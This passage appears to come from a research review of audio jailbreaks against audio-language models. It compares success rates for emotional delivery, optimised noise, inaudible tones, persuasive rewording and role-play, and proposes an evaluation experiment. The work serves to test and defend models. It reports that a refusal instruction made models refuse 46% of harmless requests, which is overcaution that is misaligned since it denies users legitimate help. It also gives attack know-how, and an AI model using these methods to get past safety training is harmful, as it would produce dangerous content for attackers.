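A speaker can keep the words of a sentence the same while changing its pitch, rhythm and loudness far more than a small transformation set allows. In *Prosody-driven Jailbreaks in Audio LLMs*, Qian and Li (2026) measured the effect of such changes by keeping the text fixed. They used speech software to voice 100 harmful requests in six styles, and kept 95 requests after checking for errors and duplicates. Five styles used the same synthetic voice, but the commanding style needed a different, lower one, so its result does not separate the effect of delivery from that of the voice.

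The table shows how many of the 95 requests succeeded against Qwen2-Audio, an open model from 2024, with one try per style. The last column gives the change in speaking rate in JND units, where one unit is a 5% change.

| Style | Successful requests | Words a minute | Tempo change in JND units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 4 (4.2%) | 150 | – |
| Panic | 38 (40.0%) | 185 | 4.3 |
| Anger | 35 (36.8%) | 175 | 3.2 |
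| Fast | 32 (33.7%) | 235 | 9.2 |
| Commanding | 29 (30.5%) | 140 | 1.4 |
| Whisper | 28 (29.5%) | 120 | 4.6 |
| Any of the six | 44 (46.3%) | – | – |

The panicked style alone succeeded with 38 of the 44 requests that succeeded in any style. Leaving out the commanding voice lowers the total to 40. The styles therefore mostly succeeded with the same requests, although some are faster than neutral speech and others slower. This fits one explanation Qian and Li suggest, that safety training included too little unusual speech of any kind. It fits less well with the idea that the model responds specifically to distress.

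These changes are far outside the set. Panic raised the average pitch and made its variance 2.4 times as large, and whispering removes most of the regular vibration that gives a voice its pitch. The fast style is the closest to a bounded transformation, because its pitch varied about as much as in neutral speech. Ordinary time-stretching could produce similar speech, but the tempo change would be about nine times the threshold.

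Qian and Li also tested emotional wording and emotional delivery separately. Emotional wording in a flat voice succeeded with 11 requests, and neutral wording in an emotional voice succeeded with 44. The 44 equals the total for all six styles, so the emotional-voice condition probably had more tries. It is fairer to compare the 11 with the 38 for a single panicked reading, and delivery still had a much larger effect than wording.

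In the same study, a single panicked recording succeeded about as often on Qwen2-Audio as a search over signal edits with 7,000 tries per request, which succeeded 41.0% of the time. A search with 500 tries succeeded 33.6% of the time. Qian and Li ran these searches themselves and do not give the counts behind the percentages, so small differences mean little.

GPT-4o was much harder to attack. Of 95 requests, 15 succeeded in at least one style, compared with about 2% in neutral speech. The recordings came from one speech synthesiser and were mainly in English, though a small trial with human speakers gave similar results. Three people each read 20 requests in a panicked voice, and 25 of the 60 recordings succeeded against the model. Each style changes several properties at once, so the study cannot show whether pitch, speed or voice quality matters most.

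The 45.8% success rate for delivery and language in the ten-model test is harder to interpret because 86% of its 2,000 recordings were not in English. Most of them therefore changed the words as well as the voice, and some of the success probably came from models having weaker safeguards in other languages.

### Optimised noise

Additive noise can be far more effective than ordinary edits when the attacker has full access to the model. *Where Does the Audio Jailbreak Live?* (Chen, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used an existing attack of this kind on Qwen2-Audio to find out which frequencies of the noise matter. Recordings of 520 harmful requests succeeded 0.8% of the time without the noise and 76.7% of the time with it. A language model judged the answers, and a comparison with one person's labels suggests that the true rate with noise was about 87%.

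The noise may well have been audible. Its only limit was a peak of 1% of full scale, about 328 steps in a 16-bit recording, between the caps of 100 and 400 in earlier attacks on speech recognisers. A limit based on masking by the speech would probably have ruled out much of the noise, because about 77% of its energy was above 1 kHz, whereas vowels have most of their energy at lower frequencies.

Chen and colleagues divided the spectrum into eight frequency bands and tested each one by removing the noise in that band, leaving the speech untouched, and running the model again. Removing any one band reduced the success rate to between 5% and 29%, with the largest drop for the highest band.

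That band also contained the most noise energy. Ranking the bands by energy gave almost the same order as ranking them by their effect on the attack (rank correlation 0.95). When the researchers redrew the boundaries so that each band had equal energy, removing any band left a success rate of 7% to 16%. A finer division into 16 bands again pointed to a narrow region near the top, from 7,520 to 7,960 Hz, but the researchers treat that result as unresolved because they had no matched control.

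Removing a whole frequency band of the noise weakened the attack more than removing the same amount of energy in scattered pieces, especially at low frequencies. But reducing the strength of all the noise by 4% to 13% left the success rate at 75% to 79%. The attack therefore depends on a detailed pattern spread across the spectrum.

An attacker who knows that some frequencies are unavailable can compute new noise for the rest. In a trial with 20 requests, noise that used a random half of the frequencies succeeded 86% of the time on average, compared with 95% for noise that used them all. Noise confined to a single band succeeded 0% of the time for one band and 25% for another, and noise confined to those two bands together succeeded 40% of the time. An attacker limited to half of the frequencies still has far more freedom than a set with five parameters allows.

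The results apply to one attack and, in practice, to one model. The researchers also tested LLaMA-Omni, but it answered 41% of the clean requests, too few to measure the effect of each band. Noise made for either model did not work on the other. Filtering a real recording would remove speech along with the noise, so the experiment doesn't show that a filter would be a good defence.

The audit doesn't show how success changes with the strength of the noise either. The researchers tried limits of half and twice the usual size, but those attacks were unstable. Their success rates fell from 84% and 76% during the search to 32% and 40% when the researchers reran the finished recordings.

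Success rates from different studies of the same model are not comparable. For Qwen2-Audio with unedited audio, the rate is 0.8% in this audit, 4.2% in Qian and Li's study and 49.1% in AJailBench. The requests in AJailBench already contain jailbreak wording, and any answer without a refusal phrase counts as a success. A rise in the rate within one study is much better evidence than a difference between studies.

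### Inaudible tones and harmful wording

One of the seven edits in *Audio Jailbreak* adds a single tone below 20 Hz or above 20 kHz, outside the range of human hearing. The paper gives no separate success rate for this edit. The set excludes it only because none of the five operations adds sound. A designer could easily add it, since the tone has only a frequency and a strength, and use the threshold of hearing in silence as its limit.

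The high tone is unlikely to reach many speech models in that form, because a recording with 16,000 samples a second cannot represent frequencies above 8 kHz. Good conversion software removes a 21 kHz tone before reducing the sampling rate. Software that skips this step turns it into a 5 kHz tone, which people can hear. Tones below 20 Hz survive the conversion, so they are more relevant for a test.

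Attacks that rely on harmful wording are at the other extreme, because they don't need to manipulate the sound. In the study by Peng and colleagues, an attack that tried 40 persuasive rewordings of each request succeeded more than 90% of the time on most models, in both text and speech.

The paper's strongest attack succeeded 96.2% of the time. In the version that produced this figure, another language model rewrote the text of the request over 30 rounds. The result is therefore mainly about wording, and a limit on changes to the waveform would not address it. The paper nevertheless classes the method as an audio attack and treats its success as evidence of weakness against direct manipulation of the signal.

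### Arguments for and against the set

The best argument for the set is that the original and altered requests sound the same, so a failure is clearly the model's fault. Fault is easier to dispute when the changes are larger. In Qian and Li's study, attacks succeeded most often with requests about self-harm (10 of 15), and Qian and Li suggest that the model may have treated distress as a sign that the speaker needed urgent help. Harmful instructions would still be the wrong response, but a good model might reasonably answer a distressed person differently. Rewording raises a similar problem, because someone has to decide whether the new request is still harmful.

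Failures in the set are also easy to describe and reproduce. A developer who learns that a model stops refusing after a 12-cent pitch shift can check the result by ear and add similar recordings to the training data. An evaluator can search the set with ordinary audio software and access to the model's answers, whereas the noise in the frequency audit needed the model's weights and 3,000 optimisation steps for each request. The search does add time, though. In the ten-model test, preparing and judging 20 edited versions took 58 seconds per request, compared with 3.3 seconds for the original alone.

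The main argument against the set is that it leaves out every attack with a high measured success rate, so a good result could be misleading. Against Qwen3-Omni, signal edits much larger than the set allows succeeded only 1% of the time in 20 tries, but the search over delivery and language succeeded 24% of the time and a single role-play request 45%. An evaluator who tested only signal edits would have considered Qwen3-Omni the safest of the ten models.

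Protection against one class of attack doesn't reliably extend to the others. *Audio Jailbreaks in Large Audio-Language Models* tested a filter that blocks malicious speech before it reaches the model. The filter reduced the success rate of openly worded jailbreaks from 17.6% to 0.4%, but the success rate of the search over delivery and language fell only from 45.8% to 44.1%.

An instruction to refuse harmful requests worked against more kinds of attack. It cut the success rate to 2.2% for signal edits, 9.8% for changes in delivery and language, and 9.7% for role-play wording. But the models then refused 46% of harmless requests, up from 17%. A model could pass a test over the whole set by refusing nearly everything, so the evaluator should also run harmless requests through the same transformations.

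The set is therefore useful for finding inconsistent decisions, but it is a poor measure of how hard a model is to attack. It would be more valuable if small edits caused many failures. These studies don't show whether they do, because their signal edits are mostly large and no study gives a separate success rate for edits below the threshold.

### Measuring success in JND units

None of these studies reports how attack success varies with the size of the edit in JND units. An experiment to measure this would start with recordings of several hundred harmful requests that a model refuses when they are unedited. Experimenters would then run listening tests on these recordings to measure the threshold for each operation.

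The experimenter would then test totals of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 units. Each level would use the same number of versions, including single operations in both directions and random combinations. At zero, the experimenter would rerun the original recordings as a control. A new group of listeners would check how audible the combinations were.

The results should give the average success rate of a single version separately from the best-of-20 rate. Detecting a rise from 1% to 2% in the single-version rate would take about 2,300 versions at each level, or more if versions of the same request tend to succeed or fail together. Eight levels would need at least 18,000 runs per model.

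If the attack success rate stayed the same from zero to one unit and rose only beyond four, the threshold limit would exclude nearly all the signal edits that work. If it rose at 0.25 units, the model's refusals would depend on differences people almost never hear, and the set would contain attacks that matter.

A second part of the experiment could add optimised noise and adjust its strength until listeners detected it as often as they detected the edits at each level. This would show how much more an attacker gains from noise than from a pitch or tempo change that is equally hard to hear.

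The experimenter should also plot each operation separately. If four JND units of pitch shift caused many more failures than an equally audible four units of tempo change, a single total in JND units would be a poor guide to how dangerous an edit is.
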